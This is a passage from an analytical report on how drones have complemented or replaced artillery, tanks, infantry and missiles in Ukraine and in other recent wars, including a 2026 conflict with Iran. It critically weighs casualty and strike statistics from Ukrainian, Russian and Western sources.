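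| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the Shadows at home | Slows the early stages, then yields |
| Bureaucratic processes | The services bought drones for Replicator, a Pentagon drone programme, through their existing contracts | Yields quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first to yield |
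| Industrial challenges | Manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but costs stay high and key parts stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Speeds up, but a minimum standard remains |
| Integration | Units must train operators and keep drones, aircraft and shells out of each other's way | Remains complex, however urgent the need |
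| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders still approve the use of force |

War mostly removes the barriers that come from disagreement, habit and fear of blame. It does much less to fix a lack of factories and trained units, so Steckler thinks that what the military builds and practises before a war will matter more than what it improvises during one.

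He bases his forecasts for wartime on varied historical comparisons. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already spent two years supplying the Allies. In Iraq, where national survival was not at stake, hundreds of people died because mine-resistant vehicles arrived several years late. By contrast, an American copy of the Shahed drone, called LUCAS, went from contract to combat against Iran in less than a year, without a total war. This was an easy case, because Iran and Russia had already shown that the design worked.

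Steckler would not remove every barrier to adoption. He would keep testing and human oversight but modernise both. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and it lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. Steckler also criticises the Pentagon's May 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74%.

### Two years or two weeks

Ukraine has removed more of these barriers than any other force Steckler describes. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average, and it now takes as little as two weeks. Because the older figure is an average and the newer one a best case, comparing them overstates the typical improvement, which is surely still large.

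Approval time matters because enemies develop countermeasures quickly. If the enemy adapts in 12 weeks, as Davis says often happens in Ukraine, a drone that takes two weeks to approve is fully useful for about ten weeks, while one that takes a year arrives after four rounds of adaptation. Britain, which is not at war, planned a fast purchasing route for uncrewed systems from April 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *Nearly 8,000 UxS delivered to the UK in the last 18 months*. Its delivery target is three months, which would use up the whole 12 weeks.

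Ukraine can move this fast partly because it can easily drop a weapon that fails. One soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it". But for a unit without pilots, training now takes longer than approving the drone. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

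More expensive weapons took much longer to reach Ukrainian units in the same war. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Foreign governments caused some of the delay, but pilots and ground crews also had to learn an unfamiliar aircraft. Under Horowitz's theory, this kind of reorganisation slows adoption.

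Steckler doubts that fully autonomous drones will get through evaluation in two weeks. Human pilots still outperform them, commanders will tolerate fewer mistakes from a machine that chooses its own targets, and the speed of evaluation depends on how fast human evaluators can work.

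## How have drones fitted alongside artillery, tanks and infantry in Ukraine?

In June 2022, Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day and wounding up to 500. Ukrainian soldiers recalled that for every round they fired, 10 to 20 came back. These figures come from press reports cited in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The paper attributes more than 70% of Ukraine's losses that year to Russian firepower.

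In September 2026 Ukrainian officials credited drones with about 70% of Russian losses. Comparing that figure with the share of Ukrainian losses caused by Russian artillery in 2022 doesn't show that drones replaced artillery, because the two figures describe different armies. Ukraine never had Russia's supply of shells, so its drones' share of Russian losses doesn't show whether Russian gunners stopped firing.

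### Scouting

Drones have taken over most scouting. Small drones supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a RUSI study based on visits to Ukrainian units, Watling (2025) calls constant observation of the battlefield the most transformative part of the war.

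Older ways of finding the enemy are still in use. Units track Russian positions by listening for their radio signals, which Watling rates as the most reliable method that doesn't give the listener away. Russia sends soldiers forward on foot partly to learn how strongly Ukrainians hold a position. Drones also have limits, as a team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes and strong wind shortens flights. Drones have probably replaced much of the work of foot patrols and forward observers, but nobody publishes counts of foot patrols, so it's hard to say how far they have declined.

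Scout drones have also made guns more useful. In 2022, some Ukrainian soldiers recalled that the first shells came nearly three hours after the Russians detected them, though one battery came under fire while it was still setting up. By 2024, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Russian units attacking a Ukrainian gun typically shelled the position to keep the crew from moving, then launched Lancet one-way attack drones one after another until one hit. If all of them missed, a larger drone could mark the gun with a laser for a guided Krasnopol shell.

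### Artillery

Russia continued massed shelling as it used more drones. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that records strikes on Ukrainian equipment, lists a total of 898 Lancet drone strikes for 2022 and 2023 and just over 1,800 for 2024, about 1,300 of them against guns and rocket launchers. Russian gunners received more ammunition in the summer of 2024, some of it North Korean, and fired about 45,000 rounds of all types a day. That October the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite, reported that two weeks of Ukrainian drone strikes had cut the Russian rate of fire by a factor of 1.5. The drones presumably did this by destroying ammunition, which reduces an enemy's shelling but does not replace artillery fire.

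The best available count for 2026 measures attacks, so it can't be compared directly with counts of rounds fired. Interia's *Rosja ma problem z lufami* (2026), a Polish news report, cites figures from the open-source group Malcontent News showing that Russian artillery attacks held steady until November, then fell from 2,600 to 1,900. Interia does not specify whether these are daily or monthly numbers. The Ukrainian veteran Yevhen Dykyi suspects that Russia is wearing out gun barrels faster than it can replace them, and Ukrainian intelligence reports that North Korea has stopped sending shells. Neither explanation has much to do with drones replacing artillery.

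Russian shelling normally rises between November and January or February because bad weather grounds many drones. This is good evidence that artillery and drones can do some of the same work. It is also a reason to keep artillery, because an army without it would lose much of its firepower in fog.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether Lancets reduced Russian shelling by comparing weekly Lancet strikes with weekly shelling events in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, but the correlations, between −0.28 and −0.31, account for roughly a tenth of the variation at most. They also looked for a delayed effect. A 10% increase in Lancet strikes was associated with about 2.8% less shelling three weeks later, but the margin of error runs from 6.4% less to 0.8% more.

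They acknowledge that this result is not statistically significant and warn against assuming that cheap drones will remove Russia's need for shells. The data are also crude, because one shelling event may involve a few rounds or several hundred. The test does not show whether Lancets replaced shelling or filled in where shells were short.

Howitzers and mortars remain fundamental on the Ukrainian side, according to Watling. A shell arrives quickly, carries more explosive than a small drone, and works in bad weather and under heavy jamming. But drones have changed how gun crews work. Each gun now operates alone from a covered pit among trees, and its crew checks for drones overhead before firing and rarely fires more than ten rounds per mission. With these precautions, guns survive well. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones destroy only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly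 claims, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the damaged ones.

### What do 70%, 80% and 95% count?

The published drone shares differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Share | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| About 70%, September 2026 | Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones, out of all Russian personnel losses | Ukraine's Defence Ministry and General Staff |
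| 70–80%, May 2026 | Russian casualties | Oleksiy Melnyk, Razumkov Center |
| About 80%, 2024–26 | Battlefield casualties | Molloy |
| 60–70%, 2024–26 | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | Molloy |
| 95%, September 2026 | Battlefield strikes | Mykhailo Fedorov, former defence minister |

The 70% comes from The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), which reports 32,739 drone casualties in September and total Russian losses of 46,230. Units record each drone hit on video in Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, and Brave1, a government agency, verifies it. The total is a General Staff estimate. If it includes lightly wounded men whom the drone count leaves out, the true share is above 70%. But units earn points for verified hits and trade the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits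 as they can, and two units may claim the same soldier. Inflated or duplicate claims would put the true share below 70%.

Melnyk, a former Defence Ministry official, gave his estimate to The Kyiv Independent, which repeats it in *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). Fedorov's figure, reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), is compatible with the 70%. If drones made 95% of strikes and caused 70% of casualties, other weapons made 5% of strikes and caused 30% of casualties, or about eight times as many per strike. A shell or glide bomb can hit several soldiers at once, while an FPV drone often targets one. The factor of eight is only an illustration, because it is unclear whether Fedorov counted a ten-round artillery mission as one strike or ten. A share of 90% also circulates, but it can't be compared with either figure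 without knowing whether it counts casualties or strikes.

The casualty count published by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, covers only his branch, so it understates the share caused by all drones. His units claimed 13,468 casualties in September, or 29% of the total, and drone crews in other units account for the rest of the 32,739 attributed to drones. Brovdi's count rose to 20,025 in November, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). The General Staff's total for that month was a record 68,104, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). His units' share was again 29%, so the share for all drones probably stayed near 70%.

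Janis Kluge of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs provides one outside check on these Ukrainian figures. He used the budgets of Russian regions, which compensate dead soldiers' families, to estimate that about 9,000 Russian soldiers a month were dying in 2026. Независен Весник's *Руската армија во Украина почна да губи 300 луѓе дневно* (2026), a Macedonian news report, gives his estimate and one from the American think tank CSIS, which put Russian losses at about 1.2 million by early 2026, including 325,000 dead. At that ratio of losses to deaths, 9,000 deaths a month imply about 33,000 losses.

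The Defence Ministry's count of Russian casualties caused by drones averaged about 31,000 a month from January to May. Either drones caused more than 90% of Russian casualties in those months, or the ministry's count is too high, or Kluge's estimate is too low. Kluge's estimate is probably somewhat low, since regions pay late and don't pay for every missing man. But the comparison is still a reason to treat the 70% as a rough figure, even though the two numbers behind it look exact.

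### More hits, about the same number of casualties

Drones hit between about 26,000 and 34,000 Russian soldiers each month from January to September 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Over the same months, the number of targets of every kind that drones hit more than doubled, according to ministry data in UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026).

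| Month, 2026 | All targets hit by drones | Soldiers killed or seriously wounded | Hits per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 3.6 |
| February | 105,300 | 26,204 | 4.0 |
| March | 157,200 | 33,989 | 4.6 |
| April | 160,730 | 33,961 | 4.7 |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 5.9 |
| June | 200,220 | 27,072 | 7.4 |
| July | 226,370 | 30,272 | 7.5 |
| August | 252,460 | 29,554 | 8.5 |
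| September | 255,930 | 32,739 | 7.8 |

Ukrainian drone contracts reportedly quadrupled from their 2025 level. Returns seem to be diminishing steeply. Between January and September, drone crews' monthly hits rose by 150,000, but the monthly casualties they caused rose by only about 3,200, or one more casualty for every 47 extra hits.

That calculation would be fair only if the extra drones had been aimed at soldiers, and many were aimed at other targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews spent the spring going after Russian drone launch sites, air defences, trucks and trains, and targeted 117 launch sites on one day in May. Hitting a launch site may save Ukrainian lives without adding much to Russian casualties. Contracts are also a poor measure of effort, because they may cover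 interceptors and long-range drones, and factories may deliver months after the order.

The number of soldiers within reach also limits how many of them drones can hit. Russia has mostly attacked in groups of one to three men since 2025, which leaves few large targets. But a shortage of targets was not the only limit in 2025, because the crews Watling watched that year could see far more targets than they could hit. By the summer of 2026, with many more drones, that may no longer have been true.

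The autumn figures are harder to reconcile with a ceiling. Between September and November, the casualties that Brovdi's units claimed rose by 49%, while total Russian losses rose by 47%. Drones apparently hit more soldiers when Russia sent more forward. Brovdi also said that the cost of each casualty averaged $1,050 over the autumn and fell to $859 in November, whereas diminishing returns would have raised it.

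His cost per casualty probably leaves out the pilots' pay and training, and the 274,850 scouting sorties that found many of the targets. Multiplied by the autumn's 50,289 casualties, it comes to about $53 million, or only $121 for each of the 435,700 strike sorties his units flew, although a cheap FPV drone costs about $500. The figure makes sense if it covers only sorties against soldiers, who made up about 27% of the targets hit. Those sorties would then have cost roughly $450 each, which is close to the price of the drone alone.

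Measuring diminishing returns would require the number of sorties aimed at soldiers each month and the number of Russian soldiers within range. The monthly totals show only that hits on soldiers grew much more slowly than hits on everything else.

### Tanks and other vehicles

Tank use near the front has fallen sharply. Ukrainian scouts detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. The May 2023 figure was high partly because Russia was waiting for a Ukrainian offensive in the south. Watling adds that Russia later used more armour, but only for planned attacks. In September 2026, Ukrainian military spokesman Viktor Trehubov said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults.

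Ukrainian loss claims partly fit this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) lists 14 tanks, 22 other armoured fighting vehicles and 515 trucks and fuel tankers for the day before. That is about 14 trucks for each armoured vehicle, compared with about 5 for the whole war. One day is a small sample, and drones now reach trucks more than 100 km behind the front, which also raises the ratio. Fourteen tanks in a day is also a lot for an army that has largely stopped attacking with them. Some of the tanks may have been well behind the front, and some of the claims may be wrong.

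The Kyiv Independent writes that drones have taken over many of the tank's roles on both sides. This is fair when it comes to destroying vehicles, since Molloy credits small drones with 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. But according to reports Mandle cites, mines or missiles had often stopped the vehicles before drones hit them.

Russia has replaced tanks in assaults mostly with soldiers on foot, sometimes on motorbikes or buggies. Drones, shells and bombs supply the firepower, and the soldiers move into the gaps. Watling considers this wasteful because Russia seldom supports the infantry who get through, and so fails to use the openings. Drones made it too dangerous to use tanks in the old way, but neither drones nor infantry do everything the tank did.

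Ukraine has kept using tanks, usually a company for each brigade. Watling reports that a tank with the right modifications can take 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones and still be repairable. One platoon had been operating four captured Russian tanks for more than a year, and the crews expected between 2 and 12 hits in each operation. Commanders want tanks to fire into trenches and to draw attacks away from the infantry. They value armoured personnel carriers even more, and prefer quickly repairable vehicles to heavier Western tanks.

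In 2026 Ukraine took armour further forward. The Institute for the Study of War reports that vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka in March, and 2 to 5 km behind them near Borova in May. Ukrainian drones made this possible by killing Russian drone pilots and shooting down their drones, which briefly left fewer drones to attack the vehicles. Drones complemented tanks here, even though enemy drones are the main danger to tanks in this war.

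The institute probably overstates the difficulty by calling such use of armour near the front "categorically impossible" in 2025, since the platoon Watling wrote about that year had by then been operating its captured Russian tanks for more than a year. Its claim that neither army can yet move large formations through the front is better supported. It also expects the advantage to last only until Russia adapts.

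### Long-range strike

Russia dropped 84,000 guided glide bombs on Ukraine and launched 2,500 missiles and 64,000 long-range drones in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the French analyst Clément Molin. The Bulgarian news report *Русия е хвърлила 84 000 управляеми авиобомби срещу Украйна през 2026 г* (2026) gives these figures and his estimates that nearly all the bombs, about half the missiles and 15–20% of the drones got through.

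Drones therefore made up 96% of long-range launches, excluding glide bombs. They made up about 90% of hits, with 9,600 to 12,800 drones and about 1,250 missiles getting through. Their share of the explosive delivered would be much lower, because a cruise missile carries several times as much as a Shahed-type drone.

Russia has kept using missiles as drones have increased. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *How many more missiles does Russia have*, counts at least 1,858 by 27 August, or almost eight a day, and Molin's total gives about the same rate to the end of November. According to RMF24's *Rosjanie będą mieli czym strzelać. Nowe doniesienia o pokaźnych zapasach* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia builds about 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 80 Kh-101 cruise missiles a month, and puts its 2026 output of drones and decoys at roughly 100,000.

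Russia has also moved from cruise missiles, many of which Ukraine shot down in February, towards ballistic ones. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and stopping them takes scarce interceptors such as the Patriot's, which the United States was supplying at about 12 a month. Slow drones can't replace these missiles, but they can help by making defenders reveal their positions and use up ammunition. Watling describes both armies using cheap one-way drones in this way at shorter range.

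The glide bomb is the clearest case of an older method whose use has grown alongside that of drones. Crewed aircraft release it 40 to 70 km from the target, beyond the reach of most air defences. Russia used more than 40,000 in 2024, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted almost 44,000 in the first eleven months of 2025. Molin counts nearly twice as many for the same months of 2026. These figures come from different sources, but differences in method are unlikely to explain all of the rise.

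Ukraine uses drones for attacks that a stronger air force would make with crewed aircraft. In May 2026 its drones were hitting trucks on roads more than 160 km behind the front. Ukraine could rarely have sent pilots there, so the drones added a new ability and replaced few flights. The Institute for the Study of War thinks drone attacks on Russian air defences may let Ukrainian pilots fly closer to the front and drop glide bombs. More fighter jets were still on the agenda when Ukrainian officials met Norway's prime minister in November 2026.

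### Supply, evacuation and holding ground

Drones have made the last few kilometres to the front so dangerous that uncrewed vehicles now do much of the transport there. Large bomber drones deliver water, food and ammunition at night, and ground robots take the heavier loads. Most of the Ukrainian units that Watling describes also prefer to evacuate the wounded by robot. A driver far behind the front steers the robot at 12 to 15 km an hour, slowly enough that a two-second video delay does little harm. An FPV pilot with the same delay would probably crash. The journey from the pick-up point to a medical post often takes two or three hours.

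Further back from the front line, supply still depends on trucks. Ukraine claims to have destroyed about 180,000 Russian trucks and fuel tankers during the war, but only about 3,200 ground robots. On the final stretch to the front, robots have replaced trucks and soldiers carrying loads, mostly because enemy drones made that stretch too dangerous for people.

Infantry still hold the ground, but now in positions of two or three soldiers, far apart, with drones watching the gaps. According to an officer quoted by Reuters and reported by UNIAN, infantry often act as observers and leave the killing to drones. Because drones have taken over part of the infantry's work, Ukraine can stop attacks with fewer soldiers. But Watling argues that Ukraine used drones to make up for a shortage of recruits, and that the resulting gaps in the line let small Russian groups slip through.

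Some of Ukraine's better units have worked out how to attack under these conditions. Watling describes seven phases, which usually take 5 to 10 days in all.

| Phase | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|
| Survey | Scout drones, after attacks on Russian drones and air defences |
| Isolate | Shells and drones hit guns, jammers and pilots; bomber drones mine the roads |
| Degrade | FPV and bomber drones attack trenches, command posts and ammunition |
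| Fix | FPV drones stay overhead so that the defenders dare not move |
| Suppress | Rockets, howitzers, jammers and machine guns on ground robots |
| Close and destroy | Infantry, tanks and armoured carriers |
| Consolidate | Fresh infantry dig new positions; drones and robots bring materials |

In the suppression phase, jamming protects the attackers from Russian drones but also interferes with their own, so unguided shells, which need no radio link, become especially valuable. Ukrainian officers told Watling that attackers lose 5–10% of their force in successful attacks of this kind, against up to 50% in failed attacks by other methods. Comparing successes with failures exaggerates the method's benefit. Few units have the training to carry out this kind of attack.

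### Did drones only fill in for missing shells?

A shortage of shells, rather than drones replacing artillery, could explain much of the rise of drones. Molloy notes that FPV drones became central to Ukraine's effort especially when artillery ammunition ran short. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that they use FPVs very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. Russia also ran short after American-made HIMARS rocket launchers began destroying its ammunition depots in mid-2022, and it turned to Lancet drones partly because its guns could no longer win by volume of fire.

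In 2024 Russian gunners had more ammunition, yet Lancet strikes reached about twice the total of the previous two years combined. A shortage of shells helps to explain why Russia started using drones in large numbers, but not why it kept adding them. The same comparison isn't possible for Ukraine, because its commanders have never had as many shells as they wanted. Molloy reports that Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025, but doesn't say whether shells became scarcer in between.

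Drones would also be attractive to an army with plenty of shells. Watling says it usually takes 8 to 10 rounds to be sure of destroying a soft target such as a truck. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite one source's finding that 43% of FPV missions hit their target, which works out to between two and three missions per hit on average, although a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Brovdi's autumn figures give the same rate, with 188,145 targets hit in 435,700 strike sorties. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans call FPVs inefficient, contrasting the 43% with the 99% reliability of an American 155 mm shell, but the 99% is the chance that the shell works as designed, and a shell that works can still miss.

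More shells would not replace the drone strikes on single soldiers that armies make only because drones are cheap. Artillery works better than drones against concrete bunkers and in fog, so an army with enough of both would probably use fewer drones than Ukraine does against hard targets and about as many against soldiers in the open.

### Officials, analysts and Russian theorists

Fedorov, the source of the 95% figure, wants Ukraine to build an "Army of Robots". Ukrainian officials have good reasons to emphasize drones, because Ukraine can make them itself and asks its partners to pay for them. But the officials' counts are the most detailed available, and they come closest to showing that drones have replaced older weapons in two tasks, killing infantry and destroying vehicles.

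The RUSI researchers see drones as one part of a larger system. Watling thinks Ukraine's heavy reliance on them made Russia's task easier, because Russia had fewer kinds of weapon to counter and could copy Ukrainian drone tactics. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that drones "have not replaced artillery" in the Russian army, and that its reliance on FPVs may fade because it arose partly from necessity. They also report that FPVs now do more than artillery against unprotected targets, which is partial substitution by this report's definitions. Both can be true if the army still fires large numbers of shells but aims fewer of them at trucks and soldiers in the open.

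Russian military writers disagree about how the army should change. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, expects guns to work singly or in small groups with more accurate ammunition. Some writers, mostly civilians, propose drone brigades with no tube artillery. Others want to abandon the Soviet method of exploiting a breakthrough by sending formations forward in successive waves. They would use continuous precision strikes to open a corridor through the defences and send small, fast units along it, some in low-profile vehicles or helicopters. Such a force would need fewer massed armoured formations but would still need vehicles and people to take ground.

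Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find no sign that the Russian army has agreed on how to use such a corridor. The army lacks the skilled, mobile troops needed to exploit one, and Russian soldiers who got through Ukrainian lines around Kupyansk often ended up surrounded.

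## Do other recent wars show the same pattern?

In Ukraine neither side controls the air, the front barely moves, and both armies have at times run short of shells. Three wars fought under other conditions help show which findings depend on those circumstances: Azerbaijan's war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, the attacks on Red Sea shipping that Yemen's Houthi movement began in 2023, and the war the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. Ukraine's fight against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea is a fourth case, because the weapons and the result differed from those on land.

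### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan opened its attack on 27 September 2020 by flying old An-2 biplanes, converted to fly without a pilot, over Armenian lines. Armenian crews who fired on them gave away their positions, which Azerbaijani operators then struck with Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli one-way attack drones. With many of the air defences gone, TB2s circled over the front, hitting tanks and guns or passing their coordinates to the artillery. Researchers who count only losses visible in photographs and videos found that Armenia lost more than 150 tanks. Such records probably exaggerate the drones' share of the losses, because drones, unlike howitzers, film their own hits.

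Tanks and infantry captured the territory. They broke through in the flat south, near the Iranian border. In November, infantry climbed through wooded hills and took the town of Shusha in fog that hampered the drones. Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days.

Without drones, Azerbaijan would have needed many more crewed jets to do the same damage in 2020. In the four-day war of April 2016, when it had few armed drones, it gained only small pieces of land. It had a larger army and budget than Armenia, so it might have won in 2020 even without drones, but more slowly and with heavier losses. Without ground forces, it would have wrecked much of Armenia's equipment but captured no land.

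Ukrainian crews used the TB2 well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but once Russia had organised its air defences the drone became too easy to shoot down, and Ukraine mostly kept it away from the front. Azerbaijan had shown that drones could do an air force's work against outdated air defences, but many people at the time drew a broader conclusion from that war.

### Missiles and drone boats in the Red Sea and Black Sea

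The Houthis used drones alongside anti-ship missiles. By mid-2025 they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships and sunk four. The first, the *Rubymar*, sank after a ballistic missile hit it in February 2024, and the Houthis used drone boats in the three later sinkings. Traffic through the Suez Canal roughly halved as shipping companies sent vessels around Africa.

Mandle argues that Houthi drones brought no operational or strategic advantage, although they forced the US Navy to intercept them with far more expensive munitions. He gives too little weight to the diversion of trade, which a country would once have needed a navy to achieve. His argument is stronger regarding the Houthis' declared aim of stopping Israel's war in Gaza, which the attacks did not achieve.

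The US Navy defended ships mainly with weapons it already had. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded its surface forces, said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns. American aircraft bombed Yemen for seven weeks that spring, until a truce that covered American ships, and the Houthis sank two more merchant ships in July. Even without drones, the Houthis would probably have frightened many shipping companies away with their missiles. Aerial drones alone would have done less, because their warheads are small relative to a large cargo ship, but the drone boats were a real threat on their own.

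Ukraine used a similar mix against a much stronger enemy. Missiles fired from the coast sank the *Moskva* in April 2022 and pushed Russian warships away from Odesa, six months before Ukraine's first large drone-boat attack on the port of Sevastopol. Drone boats then reached ships beyond the range of the coastal missiles, sinking a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks in early 2024. Cruise missiles launched from crewed aircraft hit ships in harbour, including a submarine in dry dock. Russia moved most of its larger ships east to Novorossiysk.

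The Hoover Institution essay overstates Ukraine's success when it says the Black Sea Fleet has been "destroyed". In early 2024 Ukraine claimed to have put about a third of the fleet out of action, and the remaining ships still launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Missiles began the campaign against the fleet, and drones extended it. Missiles alone would probably have kept the fleet off the Ukrainian coast. Without missiles, Russian ships might have stayed in Sevastopol behind barriers that stopped drone boats.

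### Iran's drones and missiles

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April but collapsed in July, and Iran was still attacking in late November.

Most of the weapons Iran launched were drones, mainly Shahed-type one-way attack drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* records roughly 3,000 drones and missiles aimed at the Gulf states in the first week, 71% of them drones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress that the United States and its partners had intercepted over 6,000 drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. Drones made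 up about 80% of those interceptions. They make up 96% of Russia's long-range drone and missile launches, so Iran relied more heavily on missiles than Russia does.

Iran also used drones and missiles for different purposes. Drones made up about 85% of the attacks on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a centre of trade and shipping, while missiles made up about 68% of those on Qatar, which hosts the American air base at Al Udeid. CSIS suggests that Iran used drones for cheap, persistent pressure and missiles where speed or certainty mattered more. The CSIS percentages leave out attacks on Israel. Semler reports in *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* that Iran fired 2,308 ballistic missiles in 120 days, and that 31% of its ballistic and cruise missiles went to Israel.

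Iranian drones were about 13 times as likely as ballistic missiles to come down in the UAE, though some may have hit nothing of value. By 4 March the UAE had detected 189 ballistic missiles, of which one landed on its territory, and 941 drones, of which 65 did, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Number of Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (2026). The reverse is true in Ukraine, where, by Molin's estimate, a much larger share of Russia's missiles than of its drones gets through. The most likely reason for the difference is that the UAE had plenty of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which are built to hit ballistic missiles, and a much smaller area to defend. Ukraine has few Patriots but a large and experienced defence against drones.

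Analysts disagree about how far Iran's fire declined. The UAE detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day and engaged 10 on 17 March. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) attributes the decline in the UAE's figures through 14 March to American and Israeli strikes on Iran's forces. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, sees no apparent reduction after the third day. Both are right about part of the period, because the rate fell sharply at first and then levelled off. Iran may have lost launchers, or it may have been saving missiles for a long war, and we can't tell which from launch counts.

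The weapons that got through did expensive damage. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by 1 April Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five Gulf states. Hoover's essay lists a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, an E-3 Sentry (a flying radar and command post) and five refuelling aircraft at a Saudi airfield. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the damage to bases at $4.0–9.4 billion, even though defenders intercepted up to 90% of the attacking weapons, but finds little evidence that the attacks materially restricted American operations before the first ceasefire.

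Iran's attacks remained dangerous after fighting resumed. Maariv's *למדו מרוסיה*, an Israeli news report, relays a New York Times investigation that found Iran adapting Russian tactics as American interceptors ran low. On 21 November a drone destroyed the radar of an American Patriot battery in Bahrain, according to US officials quoted by the Times in VietNamNet's *Iran phá hủy radar Patriot tại Bahrain*. A battery has only one such radar, and its launchers can't fight independently without it. Drones and missiles complement each other in this kind of attack. VietNamNet explains that when they arrive together, they use up interceptors and keep radars busy while low-flying drones slip past.

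Without drones, Iran could have mounted far fewer attacks and would have disrupted life and trade in the Gulf much less. The United States would have kept most of its costliest interceptors if Iran had had no ballistic missiles.

### American and Israeli air power

AI software helped American planners choose targets, but crewed aircraft did most of the bombing. By the April ceasefire, American forces had used 13,629 strike munitions against more than 13,000 targets, not counting Israeli strikes. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, these munitions included more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, fired from ships and submarines, and about 1,100 stealthy JASSM cruise missiles, launched from aircraft. Those two missiles made up about 15% of the total, and most of the rest were bombs and short-range missiles.

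At the start of the campaign, the Americans relied on long-range missiles, which kept ships and aircraft away from Iranian air defences. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) counts 5,197 munitions that the coalition fired in four days and concludes that the coalition was running short of long-range and defensive missiles but had plenty of bombs. Once American and Israeli strikes had destroyed enough of the air defences, pilots could fly close and drop guided bombs instead.

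The Americans preferred bombs to any missile or drone at that stage because bombs cost less per pound delivered. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, or under $100 a pound. A Tomahawk carrying the same weight costs about $2.6 million, or $2,600 a pound. LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000 and has a 40-pound warhead, or $875 a pound. These figures leave out the cost of flying the aircraft, but a bomber can carry many bombs on each flight. A LUCAS is still the better choice for a small target in a place too dangerous for pilots. The United States used some in Iran, though too few to match Iran's salvos.

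Without crewed aircraft, the United States could not have attacked nearly as many as 13,000 targets, because it may have fired almost all the Tomahawks it had in the region and cheap drones could not yet have made up the difference. Without large scouting drones, it would have had to risk pilots or leave more of Iran unwatched. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* put losses of one such drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, at around two dozen by late April. The officials quoted by the Times gave 51 by early December, plus 18 of the smaller MQ-1C, though the Pentagon disputes the figures. *اعتراف آمریکا به نابودی رادار پاتریوت در بحرین*, from Iran's state broadcaster IRIB News, repeats the Times report's price of more than $20 million each, which would mean the 69 aircraft cost at least $1.4 billion. Large drones were vulnerable in Iran even though crewed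 jets could bomb the country freely, partly because commanders sent drones where they would not send a crew.

### How the interceptors ran down

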